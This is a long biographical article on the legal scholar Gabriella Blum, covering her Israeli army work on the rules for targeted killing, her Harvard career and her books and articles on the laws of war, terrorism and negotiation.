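# Gabriella Blum: her career from Israeli government legal service to Harvard Law School

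## What did Blum study, and what did she do for the Israeli government?

Gabriella Blum is an Israeli-born legal scholar at Harvard Law School who specialises in the laws of war. She joined the faculty in the fall of 2005, after about eight years working for the Israeli government, first as a military lawyer and then as a strategy adviser. In that time she was part of a small group of army lawyers who worked out when Israel could lawfully carry out a targeted killing, meaning a state's planned killing of a specific person who is not in its custody.

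### The laws of war and the International Law Department

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, governs how the parties to a war may fight and whom they must protect. It binds both sides, regardless of who started the fighting. The rules come partly from treaties, above all the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977, and partly from custom, which forms when states follow a practice believing that the law requires or allows it.

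Two principles matter most for Blum's military work, and both are central to *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment on targeted killing. Under the principle of distinction, a military may attack combatants, but it may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The principle of proportionality allows an attack that is likely to harm civilian bystanders only if the expected harm is not out of proportion to the military advantage.

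Soldiers and police follow very different rules on killing. In *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing*, a chapter from Blum's book with a Harvard colleague, Blum and Heymann (2010) explain that a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, unarmed or retreating, without warning him or trying to capture him, because the uniform alone makes him a target. A police officer may kill only in narrow circumstances, such as an immediate threat to life, and must normally hold fire if a bystander is in danger. Which rules apply therefore matters a great deal, and this is hard to settle in a military occupation, where an army both fights and governs.

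The International Law Department handles the question for the Israel Defense Forces. It is a unit of the military's legal corps, the Military Advocate General's Corps. Geva's *Military Lawyers Making Law*, a critical study that draws on archives and interviews with fourteen of the corps's officers, dates the department to 1968, the year after Israel captured the West Bank and Gaza. The department began with three officers and had five lawyers in 1989 and twenty by 2009. Over those decades, its members went from a marginal role in military planning to a central one. INSS's biography *Pnina Sharvit Baruch* shows the range of their work. Sharvit Baruch served in the department for twenty years and headed it from 2003 to 2009. She advised commanders and government officials on armed conflict, occupation, naval law, counter-terrorism and the drawing of borders, and was a member of Israel's delegations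 to talks with the Palestinians and, in 2000, with Syria.

### Degrees, military service and the National Security Council

Blum reached the department through an unusual military track. According to The Intercept's October 2018 profile, *Israel’s Gabriella Blum Helped Write the Laws of Drone Warfare*, she finished high school in Tel Aviv too young for military service, which Israelis begin at 18. In 1991, aged 16, she entered the Academic Reserves, in which young people study for a law degree before working as army lawyers. She earned an LL.B., a first degree in law, from Tel-Aviv University in 1995 and a B.A. in economics there a year or two later. At Harvard Law School, she earned an LL.M., a master's degree, in 2001 and an S.J.D., a research doctorate in law, in 2003.

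Harvard Law School's announcement of her tenure gives the fullest official account of her military work. As a senior legal adviser in the International Law Department, she worked on Israeli-Arab peace negotiations, strategic cooperation with foreign forces and the administration of the occupied Palestinian territories. The announcement doesn't specify which negotiations or foreign partners, but the list closely matches Sharvit Baruch's description of the department's usual work. After her doctorate, Blum returned to the department to lead its counter-terrorism desk, under Sharvit Baruch's command. The Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz told McKay, in *HLS Gives Blum Tenure*, that Blum was a major when they first met and that the army regarded her as one of its most brilliant young lawyers.

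After leaving the army's legal corps, Blum took her last government post, spending about a year as a strategy adviser at the National Security Council, which is part of the Prime Minister's Office and advises the Israeli government on security strategy. Neither Harvard nor The Intercept describes what she worked on there.

The sources conflict on the order of these events. When Harvard Law School announced her appointment as an assistant professor, it wrote that she had also earned an LL.M. from Tel-Aviv University in 1999 and "then joined" the military. Its tenure announcement gives the same sequence in almost the same words. But her current faculty profile, Harvard Law School's *Gabriella Blum*, omits the Tel-Aviv LL.M. and lists seven years in the International Law Department and one at the National Security Council before the fall of 2005. Both versions cannot be right, because if she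 had joined in 1999, she would have had only six years before moving to Harvard, even without a break for study.

The Intercept says she joined the department in 1995, when she finished her law degree, and spent five years there before she began moving between the army and American universities. That sequence fits much better. She would have been in uniform from 1995 to 2000, mostly at Harvard from 2000 to 2003, back at the department in 2003, and at the National Security Council for a year before the fall of 2005. Her own account supports this. When Harvard made her an assistant professor, apparently in 2007, she said the university had been her home away from home for five years, as a student and then as a visiting teacher. She had been visiting for two years, since 2005, which leaves about three as a student.

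The sum is still about a year short of the eight years Harvard now gives. She may have served during breaks in her studies, or someone may have rounded up. Two announcements give both a place and a year for the Tel-Aviv LL.M., which is decent evidence that it is real. If it is, she earned it while serving, and the profile probably says "then joined" only because it lists all the degrees before the jobs. Harvard's profile also gives two dates for her economics degree, 1997 in the text and 1996 in the list of degrees. Both announcements give 1997, so that year is more likely, although one page may have copied another.

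### The legal rules for targeted killing

The Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israeli rule, began in September 2000. Israel had killed individual enemies in secret for decades, but that November it began to do so as declared policy, in territory its army occupied. On December 31, 2000, army snipers shot dead Thabet Thabet, a dentist and a figure in the Palestinian party Fatah, in daylight in his home town of Tulkarm in the West Bank. Many people knew him as a supporter of peace; the Israeli government later said that he had led an armed militia. According to The Intercept, the army's chief of staff then called the International Law Department to ask how such a killing could be legal.

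Daniel Reisner, the head of the department, took up the question with Blum, Sharvit Baruch (then his deputy) and a few others. They first had to decide what kind of situation they were in. Blum recalled that it did not look like ordinary law enforcement, but that calling it a war raised the question of what kind of war. It could not be a war between states, because Israel did not regard Palestine as a state, and it did not fit well as a civil war either. The lawyers thought the rules of policing were no longer adequate, but they were unwilling to give the army every power that a soldier has in war. Reisner called the situation an "armed conflict, short of war", a phrase that Sharvit Baruch conceded has no legal meaning.

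Under that heading they wrote three rules. First, the army could target only people who took a direct and active part in hostilities, not mere members of an armed group. In practice, this allowed it to target a commander who ordered a suicide bombing but not the technician who built the bomb. Second, the army could not kill someone when arrest was feasible. Third, it had to make every effort to spare civilians. Soldiers on an ordinary battlefield have no duty to arrest rather than kill, and Reisner called the second rule "a total invention" that sounded like law enforcement. The attorney general approved the rules without objection, and the army adopted them as guidelines.

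Israel's allies did not accept this at first. In July 2001 the American ambassador, Martin Indyk, publicly condemned the killings as extrajudicial, and an international commission led by former senator George Mitchell told the department that terrorists were criminals and that Israel could only arrest them. American opposition ended after the September 11 attacks. The lawyers also worried that the soldiers they advised might be prosecuted in foreign courts.

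It is hard to establish how much of this was Blum's own work. She was 25, and junior to both Reisner and Sharvit Baruch. The Intercept places her among those who took the lead, but doesn't credit any particular rule to her. She describes debates over how good the intelligence had to be, who could authorise a strike, and whether a fifteen-year-old in a Hamas uniform became a target by throwing a petrol bomb, or a stone. "You had to make stuff up as you went along," she said, though she denied that the lawyers were inventing a story to excuse whatever the army did. A Harvard LL.M. normally takes one academic year, so a degree in 2001 would put her in Massachusetts on the day that Thabet died. She may have worked on the rules during visits home or from a distance, or the drafting may have continued long after the chief of staff's call. The Intercept's remark that she came and went is consistent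 with any of these.

An early and difficult test of the rules came in July 2002, when an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza City home of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing. The bomb killed him and more than a dozen civilians, many of them children. A group of air force pilots later refused to fly such missions. According to the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, a human rights organisation, the army killed about 300 militants and 150 civilians in the first five years of the policy.

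The same organisation had petitioned Israel's Supreme Court in early 2002 to stop the killings, and the department had to defend its rules there. When the court ruled in December 2006, Blum was already teaching at Harvard. The judges departed further from the government's case than The Intercept suggests when it describes them as embracing the department's arguments and adding one condition, a committee to review strikes that killed civilians. They rejected the government's claim that the matter was unfit for a court to decide. They also refused to recognise "unlawful combatants", a category that would have left militants with neither a civilian's protection nor a soldier's rights, and held that militants were civilians who lost their immunity while they took a direct part in the fighting. The army needed strong and well-verified information before it struck, and it bore a heavy burden of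 proof. It had to arrest a suspect instead if it could do so without too great a risk to soldiers. Harm to bystanders had to be proportionate, and an independent investigation had to follow each attack, with compensation in suitable cases. Within those limits, the judges said, no one could declare in advance that all targeted killings were lawful or that all were unlawful.

In 2010 the US Justice Department drew on reasoning from the Israeli case in a memorandum that justified killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and jihadist propagandist in Yemen. The Intercept presents the borrowed passage as the argument of Blum's old unit, but its key phrase, that arrest and trial "are not means which can always be used", also appears in the court's summary of its judgment. The American lawyers therefore relied at least as much on the judges as on the unit.

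### What Blum came to doubt

By 2018 Blum thought the practice had gone beyond its justification, telling The Intercept, "What troubles me most is that the exception has exceeded its logic." The department had told the court that killing was not a punishment or a substitute for trial, and that the army needed information tying a person to a present threat. She doubted that many of the dead had been so closely tied to one, and said that, given how many people the United States had killed, they obviously could not all have been. She believed that in Israel the killings had become partly a way for leaders to show a frightened public that they were doing something. She also blamed legal advice, because once lawyers have called a measure legal, commanders see little reason to hold back, and people confuse what is legal with what is moral or wise.

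The profile's headline says Blum harbours "regrets", which overstates what she said. She called the department's conclusions "the right legal answers to a real problem" and said she did not regret them. Asked about the later spread of the practice, she said, "I don't feel responsible for that. Even though I'm sure I am." She added that it did not weigh on her morally.

Blum had expressed these doubts before. In 2010, she and Heymann warned in nearly the same words that "exceptional measures tend to exceed their logic". In *The Role of the Client*, an article about American government lawyers, Blum (2009) argued that responsibility for a policy lies with the government that chooses it, and that officials too often ask what is legal when they should ask what to do. Her answer to The Intercept separates the roles of lawyers and officials in the same way, holding that the lawyers answered the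 legal question correctly and others used the answer too freely.

### Noura Erakat's objection

Noura Erakat, a human rights attorney and legal scholar, thinks the legal answer was wrong from the start. She made her case in an Intercept interview, *Why Israel’s — and America’s — Legal Justifications for Assassinations Don’t Add Up*, published the same month as the profile. She disputes Blum's claim that the history of the laws of war had not fully anticipated this mixture of fighters and civilians in occupied land. She says states wrote the two Additional Protocols of 1977 to deal with guerrilla warfare, and Israel declined to accept them because of what each implied. The First Protocol covers wars against colonial domination and foreign occupation. Applying it would have meant treating the Palestinians as a nascent state, whose fighters could lawfully attack Israeli soldiers and would become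 prisoners of war if captured. The Second covers civil wars, and applying it would have meant treating the Palestinians of the territories as part of Israel's own society. That left the law of occupation, which Erakat says limits an occupier to police powers and so rules out targeted killing. She thinks the department invented "armed conflict, short of war" to escape all three.

The two women agree that the category was new, and Reisner boasted of it. They differ over whether the lawyers were filling a gap or avoiding rules they disliked. Geva's interviews give some support to the second view. David Yahav, who commanded the unit during the first Intifada of 1987, told Geva that his lawyers had found no precedents and had to create the law themselves. That the same office found gaps in the law in two successive uprisings makes those gaps look less like an accident of history. Geva also cautions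 against taking military lawyers' accounts of their own work as plain fact, and the same caution applies to Blum's recollections, which date from nearly two decades later.

One weakness in Erakat's argument from the Protocols is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, unless its rules have also become customary law. Her argument from occupation does not depend on whether Israel signed. It is strongest where the army controlled the ground and could make arrests, and weaker in a place like the middle of Gaza City. Blum and Heymann note that Israel had stationed no soldiers there since 1994 and that any attempt to seize Shehadeh would have meant a battle.

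Instead of using the department's new category, the Supreme Court classed the fighting as an international armed conflict, an existing legal type. It took its test for direct participation from the First Protocol, whose wording on that point it treated as customary law. Existing law could therefore handle the case, as Erakat maintains, and, as the department had maintained, it did not forbid every targeted killing. But the court also held that a Palestinian militant runs the same risk of attack as a soldier and has none of a soldier's rights, including the right to be a prisoner of war. The judgment thus left in place the imbalance at the core of Erakat's complaint.

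## How did she become a Harvard professor, and what has she done there?

Blum returned to Harvard directly from government work in the fall of 2005 as the Learned Hand Visiting Assistant Professor of Law. She joined the permanent faculty in 2007, won tenure in 2011 and held an endowed chair by the spring of 2012. Since at least 2021, she has also run the graduate programme in which she once studied.

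### From visitor to tenured professor

Harvard Law School announced, almost certainly in 2007, that Dean Elena Kagan, later a US Supreme Court justice, had hired Blum as an assistant professor. The announcement is undated, but in it the school described Blum's first book, which Harvard University Press published in 2007, as "recently released." The job was on the tenure track, meaning that the faculty would later vote on whether to keep her permanently. Only seven of the school's 90 full-time faculty members were on the tenure track, while 75 already had tenure. Kagan said Blum would bring "wonderful depth to our international program" and praised her combination of scholarship and practical experience. Blum's first courses in the new post were to be public international law and international negotiation.

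The faculty voted in March 2011 to give her tenure, less than four years after she took up the post. She was on a fellowship at New York University's Tikvah Center for Law & Jewish Civilization at the time. Martha Minow, the dean who followed Kagan, called her a "triple threat", meaning that she excelled in scholarship, teaching and public debate. Two senior professors also praised her to McKay of *The Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper. Philip Heymann said that Blum had seen and done things that others "have only had to think about", and that she did not accept common beliefs about war or terrorism just because they were common. Alan Dershowitz thought her knowledge of the laws of war was unmatched on the faculty and called her promotion "the most natural ascension in my 47 years" there.

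None of the four was neutral. Kagan and Minow were announcing their own school's appointments, Heymann had written a book with Blum, and Dershowitz had known her since her army days. Dershowitz also said that the vote had "wide-spread consensus", but he was a supporter and gave no vote count. The tributes are better evidence of what Harvard wanted from her. All four mentioned her practical experience, nearly all of which came from the Israeli army.

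Her teaching after the vote also drew on it. Harvard Law School announced that she would teach international humanitarian law and lead a workshop on covert operations, espionage and intelligence gathering with Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department office that gives the US president legal advice. She was also to run the school's international law workshop with William Alford, then the vice dean in charge of graduate students, a job she later held.

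### Two articles from 2010

Most criminal law has a defence of necessity. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard has a good defence to a burglary charge, because he avoided a worse harm than he caused. The laws of war have no such defence, so a soldier who breaks them is a war criminal even if he meant to prevent much greater suffering and succeeded.

In *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"* (2010), Blum argues that this strictness works against the humanitarian purpose of the rules. She considers arguments from moral duty, consequences and the nature of international institutions for making the laws of war more absolute than ordinary criminal law, and finds none convincing. She then sketches a new defence, which she calls humanitarian necessity. Under certain conditions, it would clear a person who broke the laws of war for a greater humanitarian good. The central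 condition is that the act must benefit the enemy's people rather than the person's own.

Her first case study is the Israeli army's "Early Warning Procedure". Before storming a house to arrest a wanted man, soldiers got a Palestinian neighbour to urge him to come out. Israel's Supreme Court banned the practice in 2005 because an army may not use the civilians of occupied territory in its operations. Yet a surrender could save the lives of everyone else in the house, who were also Palestinians and therefore the kind of beneficiaries Blum's condition requires.

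The condition prevents the most obvious abuse, in which an army excuses an atrocity by claiming that it saved its own soldiers. It does not settle the hardest cases. Defenders of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have long argued that an invasion would have killed more Japanese people than the bombs did. A commander who wants to break a rule can often make a similar claim, and he is badly placed to judge whether it is true.

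*The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010) starts from the rule that a soldier's uniform alone makes him a target. Blum describes this as a bargain in which the law sacrifices combatants to protect civilians. Under this rule, soldiers retreating in Iraq and soldiers playing soccer in Bosnia are lawful targets. She doubts that killing such soldiers is still necessary, because armies now do much of their work through civilians, individual soldiers matter less to the outcome than they once did, and better technology gives a military more choice about whom it attacks and how.

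She proposes two changes. The first would add a test of threat to the principle of distinction, so that a military could not directly attack a combatant who poses no real danger. The second would require soldiers to use the least harmful means, capturing or disabling an enemy instead of killing him whenever feasible. In effect, this would extend her old army unit's arrest rule for targeted killings to all enemy soldiers.

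Defenders of the existing rule have given three main answers. Some see a soldier as part of his state, which may use his life as it chooses. Others hold that soldiers are guilty and deserve what happens to them in war, which is hard to maintain about conscripts. The much stronger, practical answer is that soldiers cannot apply such limits in the middle of a battle, and that trying to do so could make matters worse. Blum's qualifier "whenever feasible" meets part of this objection, but someone still has to decide what is feasible, often within seconds and under fire. The Israeli rule applied to planned operations against named people, with time to consider an arrest, so its use there is little evidence of how a platoon would manage in a firefight. In a 2017 chapter with the same title, Blum proposed the same two amendments again.

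### The Hauser chair and "The Fog of Victory"

After Blum won tenure, Harvard made her the Rita E. Hauser Professor of Human Rights and Humanitarian Law. Rita Hauser, an international lawyer, and her husband Gustave, both graduates of the law school, had established the chair in 2006. Human rights law and humanitarian law set different rules for when a state may kill, and much of Blum's writing deals with when one should take precedence over the other.

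New holders of Harvard chairs customarily give a lecture, and Blum gave hers, "The Fog of Victory", on April 10, 2012. Harvard Law School gives the date without a year, but the lecture was on a Tuesday, according to *Gabriella Blum's Chair Lecture*, a post on the national security law site Lawfare. Minow introduced her, and 2012 was the only year between Blum's tenure and the end of Minow's time as dean in which April 10 fell on a Tuesday.

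Blum told her audience that legal scholars had written almost nothing about victory, and that they could not hope for a workable doctrine for regulating war without knowing what victory means today. The laws of war apply equally to winners and losers, but several of their main tests depend on what an army is trying to achieve. Nobody can say whether an action is militarily necessary, or whether it brings a military advantage that could justify some civilian deaths, without some idea of the army's aim.

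For most of history, victory in war was fairly clear, since the winner took land, treasure or trade routes. Blum quoted a joke by the comedian Bill Maher, "Next time you fight a war for oil, get some oil", to show that modern law does not allow this, because the oil belongs to the people who live above it. "The most a state can win for itself is security", she said, though human rights ideas have also led states, mostly liberal democracies, to fight for the rights of other countries' citizens. Neither goal has an obvious end point, because no document, even a signed surrender, can certify that a threat has gone or that a population is free.

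Blum (2013) took the argument further in *The Fog of Victory*, the article that grew out of the lecture. She claims that the military and civilian sides of war have become so entangled, both during the fighting and in ending it, that we can hardly judge whether a modern war is just by rules written mainly about combat. An army trying to build a stable government may obey every rule on targeting and still fail to build one. The *European Journal of International Law* published a ten-page reply in the same volume, *Some Observations Regarding Gabriella Blum's "Fog of Victory"* (Dunlap, 2013).

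She returned to the subject in *Prizeless Wars, Invisible Victories* (2017). States used to go to war to expand their territory, convert people to their religion, collect debts or punish a broken treaty, and these reasons were considered ethical at the time. Modern law allows war only as a last resort and in self-defence. Blum regards this change as undoubted progress, but with a downside. Her account of the law is sound, but it is a less accurate description of what governments attempt. Russia, for example, annexed Crimea in 2014 and laid claim to four more Ukrainian regions in 2022.

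### Writing on what states owe

In another group of articles, Blum asks what the law should demand of states. She summarises several of them in *Blum, Gabriella*, her page in Harvard's open-access repository, DASH. *On a Differential Law of War* (2011) considers whether the United States, as the strongest military power, should accept stricter limits than the Taliban or the North Korean army. Trade and climate agreements already require more of countries that can do more, and Blum examines whether the same reasoning applies to war. Without settling the question, she identifies the assumptions an answer depends on, including how far weaker forces would exploit the extra limits on a stronger enemy and whether those limits would make strong states less willing to go to war.

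*The Crime and Punishment of States* (2013) takes a firmer position. International lawyers used to talk about punishing states, but now they talk only about preventing threats and reserve punishment for individuals. Blum thinks lawyers made this change because they put peace ahead of justice and feared that punishment would humiliate whole nations. She argues that prevention can be harsher than punishment. Punishment is limited by the crime it answers, while a state acting to prevent threats can always find another one. Prevention can also do too little, because a government that massacres its own people may threaten nobody abroad. Her examples are the debates over striking first in self-defence and over humanitarian intervention. Her argument that prevention can be harsher has much in common with her later criticism of the spread of targeted killing.

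Blum wrote *War for the Wrong Reasons* (2014) with John Goldberg, a specialist in private law who is now dean of the law school. They were replying to the philosopher Frances Kamm, who holds that a state may sometimes start a war for opportunistic reasons without acting wrongly. Blum and Goldberg argue that criminal and tort law judge individual violence by a framework that conflicts with hers. They accept that the modern law of war allows some opportunistic acts, but on terms that do not support Kamm's argument.

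Her two most recent articles on Harvard Law School's list continue these interests. *The Shadow of Success* (2023) is about how international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes, "has come to shape the battlefield". She had already discussed its effect on war in her chair lecture, and the word "shadow" suggests that she sees a drawback to its success. She also wrote about the subject for a military readership, in a post of the same title for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. *What's Wrong with Not Apologizing* (2024) is about apologies between states and their bearing on the rule of law. The subject fits her earlier argument that international law lost something when it stopped speaking of states' crimes, since a state that apologises admits to a wrong. In July 2026 Harvard listed no publication of hers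 from 2025 or 2026.

### Brookings, negotiation and the vice deanship

By the time of her chair lecture, Blum was also co-director of the Harvard Law School-Brookings Project on Law and Security, run jointly with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Her counterpart there, according to Cato Unbound's *Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh*, was Benjamin Wittes, a former *Washington Post* editorial writer who specialises in counter-terrorism law and later wrote a book with her. Her work with Brookings seems to have ended, since Brookings now describes her as a former nonresident senior fellow and her Harvard profile doesn't mention the project. The profile does list her seat on the executive board of the Program on Negotiation, a Harvard-based centre for research and teaching on how people settle disputes.

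Her largest administrative job is vice dean for the Graduate Program and International Legal Studies. Alford held it for eighteen years before Mark Wu, an expert on trade law, replaced him in the summer of 2020, according to Harvard Law School's *Professor Mark Wu, the new vice dean for the Graduate Program* (2020). Harvard Law Today's *A new academic year begins, one step at a time* shows that Blum had the title by August 2021, when she welcomed that year's students. Wu went on leave in 2021 to advise the US Trade Representative, according to Harvard Law School's *Mark Wu*, which is probably why Blum replaced him.

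The Graduate Program runs the LL.M. and the S.J.D., both of which Blum took at Harvard, and hosts visiting scholars and researchers. In Harvard Law School's *Welcome to the Graduate Program*, her letter to applicants, she writes that about 180 students from more than 60 countries enter the LL.M. each year, and that dozens more are working towards the S.J.D. Nearly all the LL.M. students already have a law degree from abroad. Her International Legal Studies role mostly serves students who want to work on law outside the United States, and helps them do research, study or take public-interest jobs overseas.

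Wu described the work to Harvard Law Today soon after he started, in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. With classes online and students spread across the world, he and his colleagues added a dozen courses, including one on corporations that met in the middle of the night in Massachusetts so that people in Europe, Africa and Asia could attend by day. The pandemic was still affecting the program when Blum took over. Her first incoming class had 184 LL.M. students, and another 33 came back from the year before to finish their degrees in person.

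Blum runs the programme with Nancy Pinn, who oversees its operations, and a faculty committee that decides academic policy and admissions. Pinn has worked there since 2001 and became assistant dean in August 2025. In the summer of 2026 Harvard Law School listed Blum as vice dean and Hauser Professor, and as faculty director of PILAC, its research programme on the law of armed conflict.

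## What do her three books argue, and who wrote them with her?

In each of her three books, Blum asks what law and negotiation can still do about a danger that she thinks nobody can remove altogether. *Islands of Agreement* (2007), which she wrote alone, is about conflicts that will not end. *Laws, Outlaws, and Terrorists* (2010), written with Philip Heymann, is about terrorism. *The Future of Violence* (2015), written with Benjamin Wittes, is about technology that lets individuals attack each other from far away.

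### Islands of Agreement

The idea for Blum's first book came from a military posting. In 1996, fighting across the border between Israel and Lebanon killed and wounded hundreds of civilians, most of them in Lebanon. The United States then brokered a deal to protect civilians while the fighting went on, and a group from the United States, France, Israel, Lebanon and Syria monitored it. According to Harvard Law School, the Israeli army assigned Blum, a young officer, to work with the group in 1997. She doubted that sworn enemies could keep such a deal, but it lasted four years, and she began to look for others like it.

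Harvard traces the book to this experience and doesn't link it to her doctorate. She finished the doctorate in 2003, about midway between the posting and the book, so the thesis may well have been an early version of the book, but that is a guess.

Blum disagrees with the many scholars of negotiation who treat conflict as a disease that rational discussion can cure. She thinks too many governments and peoples want their conflicts to continue. She cites the letters that Albert Einstein and Sigmund Freud exchanged in 1932 on whether mankind could end war, and she leans towards Freud, who doubted it. But she still sees a use for diplomacy. In *Islands of Agreement*, Blum (2007) treats the conflict as only one part of the relationship between two hostile states, which may also trade, fish the same waters or share a river. Negotiators who work only for a final peace neglect the things that "fall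 outside the conflict yet inside the relationship". She would have them look for limited matters on which both sides can gain, and settle those while the main quarrel continues.

The practice dates back at least to 1406, when England and France agreed to leave each other's fishermen alone while they fought. Blum's three case studies are India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey, and Israel and Lebanon. Her best-known example is the Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960. It gives India the use of the three main eastern rivers of the Indus basin and gives Pakistan most of the water from the three main western ones. India may use the western rivers only in limited ways, such as for hydroelectric plants that store little water. A commissioner from each country exchanges data and tries to settle disputes. Neither government had to give up its claim to Kashmir, and the treaty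 outlasted the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999.

The treaty was intact when Blum's book came out, but India suspended it in 2025. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied any part in the attack and warned that it would treat a diversion of its water as an act of war. The two countries fought for four days in May, and the ceasefire did not restore the treaty, which has no clause that lets one side suspend it. India's home minister said in June that the treaty would never be restored. The same month, a court of arbitration ruled that India's decision did not stop it from hearing Pakistan's complaints, but India rejected the ruling.

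The suspension weakens the example without destroying it. The treaty had lasted sixty-five years, a long time for any agreement between enemies, and millions of farmers depended on it. But India had found that it could use the treaty to put pressure on Pakistan in their main dispute. Pakistan is downstream and needs the treaty much more than India does, so India could threaten it while risking little itself. Another agreement between the two has held up better. Every January, most recently in 2026, they exchange lists of their nuclear sites, which they have promised not to attack. Each would lose about as much as the other if that promise failed. Limited agreements probably last longest when both sides have a similar stake in them, which is a narrower claim than saying that enemies can cooperate.

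Blum hopes that small agreements will grow into larger ones, as she believes they did between Greece and Turkey, but she admits that this may be wishful thinking. Calling herself a "hopeful pessimist", she told Harvard Law School, "I don't think every conflict is resolvable. But I think we should try." She worries most that diplomats will miss modest gains while they pursue a peace they cannot get. However, an agreement that makes a war easier to bear may also help it continue. The Lebanese deal protected civilians but did nothing to end the fighting between soldiers and militiamen. Israel and Hezbollah, the main Lebanese armed group, fought a much larger war in 2006.

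A review published by the American Political Science Association, *Islands of Agreement* (2008), describes the whole book as built on the assertion that some conflicts cannot be resolved. It is hard to know in advance which conflicts those are. Northern Ireland looked like one for most of thirty years, until the 1998 peace agreement. Blum's advice can still hold if her premise is wrong, since a limited agreement can save lives whether or not peace comes later. The Lebanese case was also less new to specialists than to most readers. In *Islands of Agreement* (2009), a review of the book for international lawyers, the law professor Geoffrey Watson pointed to two earlier works by Adir Waldman on the monitoring group.

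### Laws, Outlaws, and Terrorists

Heymann, who died in 2021, was a Harvard criminal law professor with a long career in the US Justice Department. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's announcement of the book's 2010 prize, he argued the government's cases under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, helped prosecute the Watergate scandal, ran the department's criminal division under Carter and was deputy attorney general, its second-highest official, under Clinton. He added a prosecutor's understanding of terrorism to Blum's knowledge of how an army's lawyers thought about it.

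They criticize the George W. Bush administration, which they say treated the fight against terrorism as a "No-Law Zone", where neither peacetime law nor the laws of war put real limits on the president. They concede that both kinds of law were designed for other problems. Harvard Law School describes their answer as a third set of rules, built from the principles of criminal law and the laws of war. A government would start from one of these bodies of law and could depart from its rules where terrorism required it, but not from the values behind them. They apply this method to killing, detention and interrogation.

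Blum and Heymann discuss targeted killing through a hypothetical case, in which an identified man is plotting an attack on the United States from a country where the law is weak. If the United States asks for his arrest, the attack may happen first, or the local authorities may soon release him. The rules of war would let the United States kill him, but also any other member of his organisation, whatever their role, and the Bush administration recognised no geographical limit on such killings. Peacetime law with an exception for self-defence is narrower, and Blum and Heymann think it more legitimate, but it is hard to call killings exceptional when a government carries out hundreds of them.

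They therefore set conditions, building on those of the Israeli Supreme Court, that they think should apply whichever body of law a government starts from:

- The country where the suspect is living must be unable or unwilling to stop him in time, and capture must not be feasible.
- He must be actively and directly involved in terrorism.
- The attackers must confirm who he is and what he has done, using intelligence from separate sources, and must be able to call off the strike if they have doubts.
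- They must take more care to protect bystanders than on an ordinary battlefield, because they choose the time and the weapon. The government should generally compensate innocent people whom it harms.
- The need must be urgent.

An American strike in Yemen in November 2002 shows how the conditions work. A drone fired on a car carrying al-Harethi, whom the United States suspected in the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, and four other people, one of them an American citizen. Yemen had approved the attack, which largely solved the problem of acting on foreign soil. But Blum and Heymann say that Yemen could not lawfully approve a killing if its own forces could take the man alive. Those forces had lost eighteen soldiers trying to capture him in December 2001, so the United States had a good case that arrest was not feasible. It also needed evidence that he was still planning attacks, because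 his suspected part in an old bombing was not enough, and it needed to consider who else was in the car.

The condition on bystanders can let targets escape, which may lead to more deaths later. After the bomb that killed Salah Shehadeh in 2002 also killed many children, Israel used a bomb a quarter of the size against a meeting of senior Hamas leaders in Gaza. It destroyed the top floor of the house, and all the leaders escaped. Blum and Heymann write that the leaders had left the room seconds earlier, while The Intercept says they had met on the ground floor. Either way, a larger bomb would probably have killed them, along with the families in the building. Avi Dichter, then head of Israel's internal security service, later said that nobody knew how many Israelis had died because of the decision to use the smaller bomb.

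Even a lawful killing may be unwise. When Israel killed Hezbollah's leader in 1992, the more capable Hassan Nasrallah replaced him, and the group took revenge with two bombings in Buenos Aires that killed more than a hundred people. Killing someone also makes it impossible to question him. But the authors cite reports that killing Palestinian leaders weakened their groups and sometimes led to calls for a ceasefire.

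The weakest part of the scheme is its enforcement. Blum and Heymann do not want judges to approve strikes in advance, because judges lack the expertise to assess intelligence. That leaves the decision with the officials who want to carry out the strike. In 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder publicly accepted conditions much like theirs, including an imminent threat and no feasible way to capture the suspect. Yet by 2018 the United States had carried out at least 850 such attacks in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia and killed more than 4,000 people, according to figures that The Intercept took from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. By then Blum herself had come to doubt that the practice was still exceptional. The book contains an earlier warning in a footnote, where Blum and Heymann observe that Israel, fighting Hamas in Gaza in 2008, struck many Hamas members who might not have met the strict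 tests its Supreme Court had set only two years before.

The detention chapter deals with people held outside a combat zone. These cases are hard because an army may hold captured soldiers until a war ends, but a war on terrorism has no obvious end, and someone seized far from any fighting may not be a fighter. Here and on interrogation, the authors again reject unlimited discretion for the president. According to *Laws, Outlaws, and Terrorists*, a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, which also sponsored the series in which the book appeared, they argue that Bush's harsh measures were authorised too broadly, did too much harm and often made the country less safe. They accept that a severe attack might justify a different balance between security and law, but only after reasoned judgement. They also link detention to targeted killing. If detaining and trying a suspect means years in court,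 killing him becomes the easier choice, so a government that makes lawful detention unworkable may kill more people.

*Laws, Outlaws, and Terrorists* (Blum and Heymann, 2010) also has a chapter on government lawyers and another on negotiating with terrorists. Blum and Heymann want the United States to seek moral support in the communities that terrorists come from. Since no government can eliminate the risk, they urge Americans to prepare for the next attack and control their fear, because overreaction does its own damage.

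The book won the $10,000 Roy C. Palmer Civil Liberties Prize, which Chicago-Kent awards for work on the tension between liberty and security. The targeted-killing chapter had already appeared as an article, which Opinio Juris' *Gabriella Blum and Philip Heymann on Targeted Killing* (2010) called "a fine essay". Michael Chertoff, Bush's former secretary of homeland security, endorsed the book despite disagreeing with some of its conclusions. Jonathan Eric Lewis reviewed it in a US Air Force journal, in *Laws, Outlaws, and Terrorists*. He found it clear, and persuasive on targeted killing, but thought that specialists would learn little and that the phrase "No-Law Zone" was partisan hyperbole.

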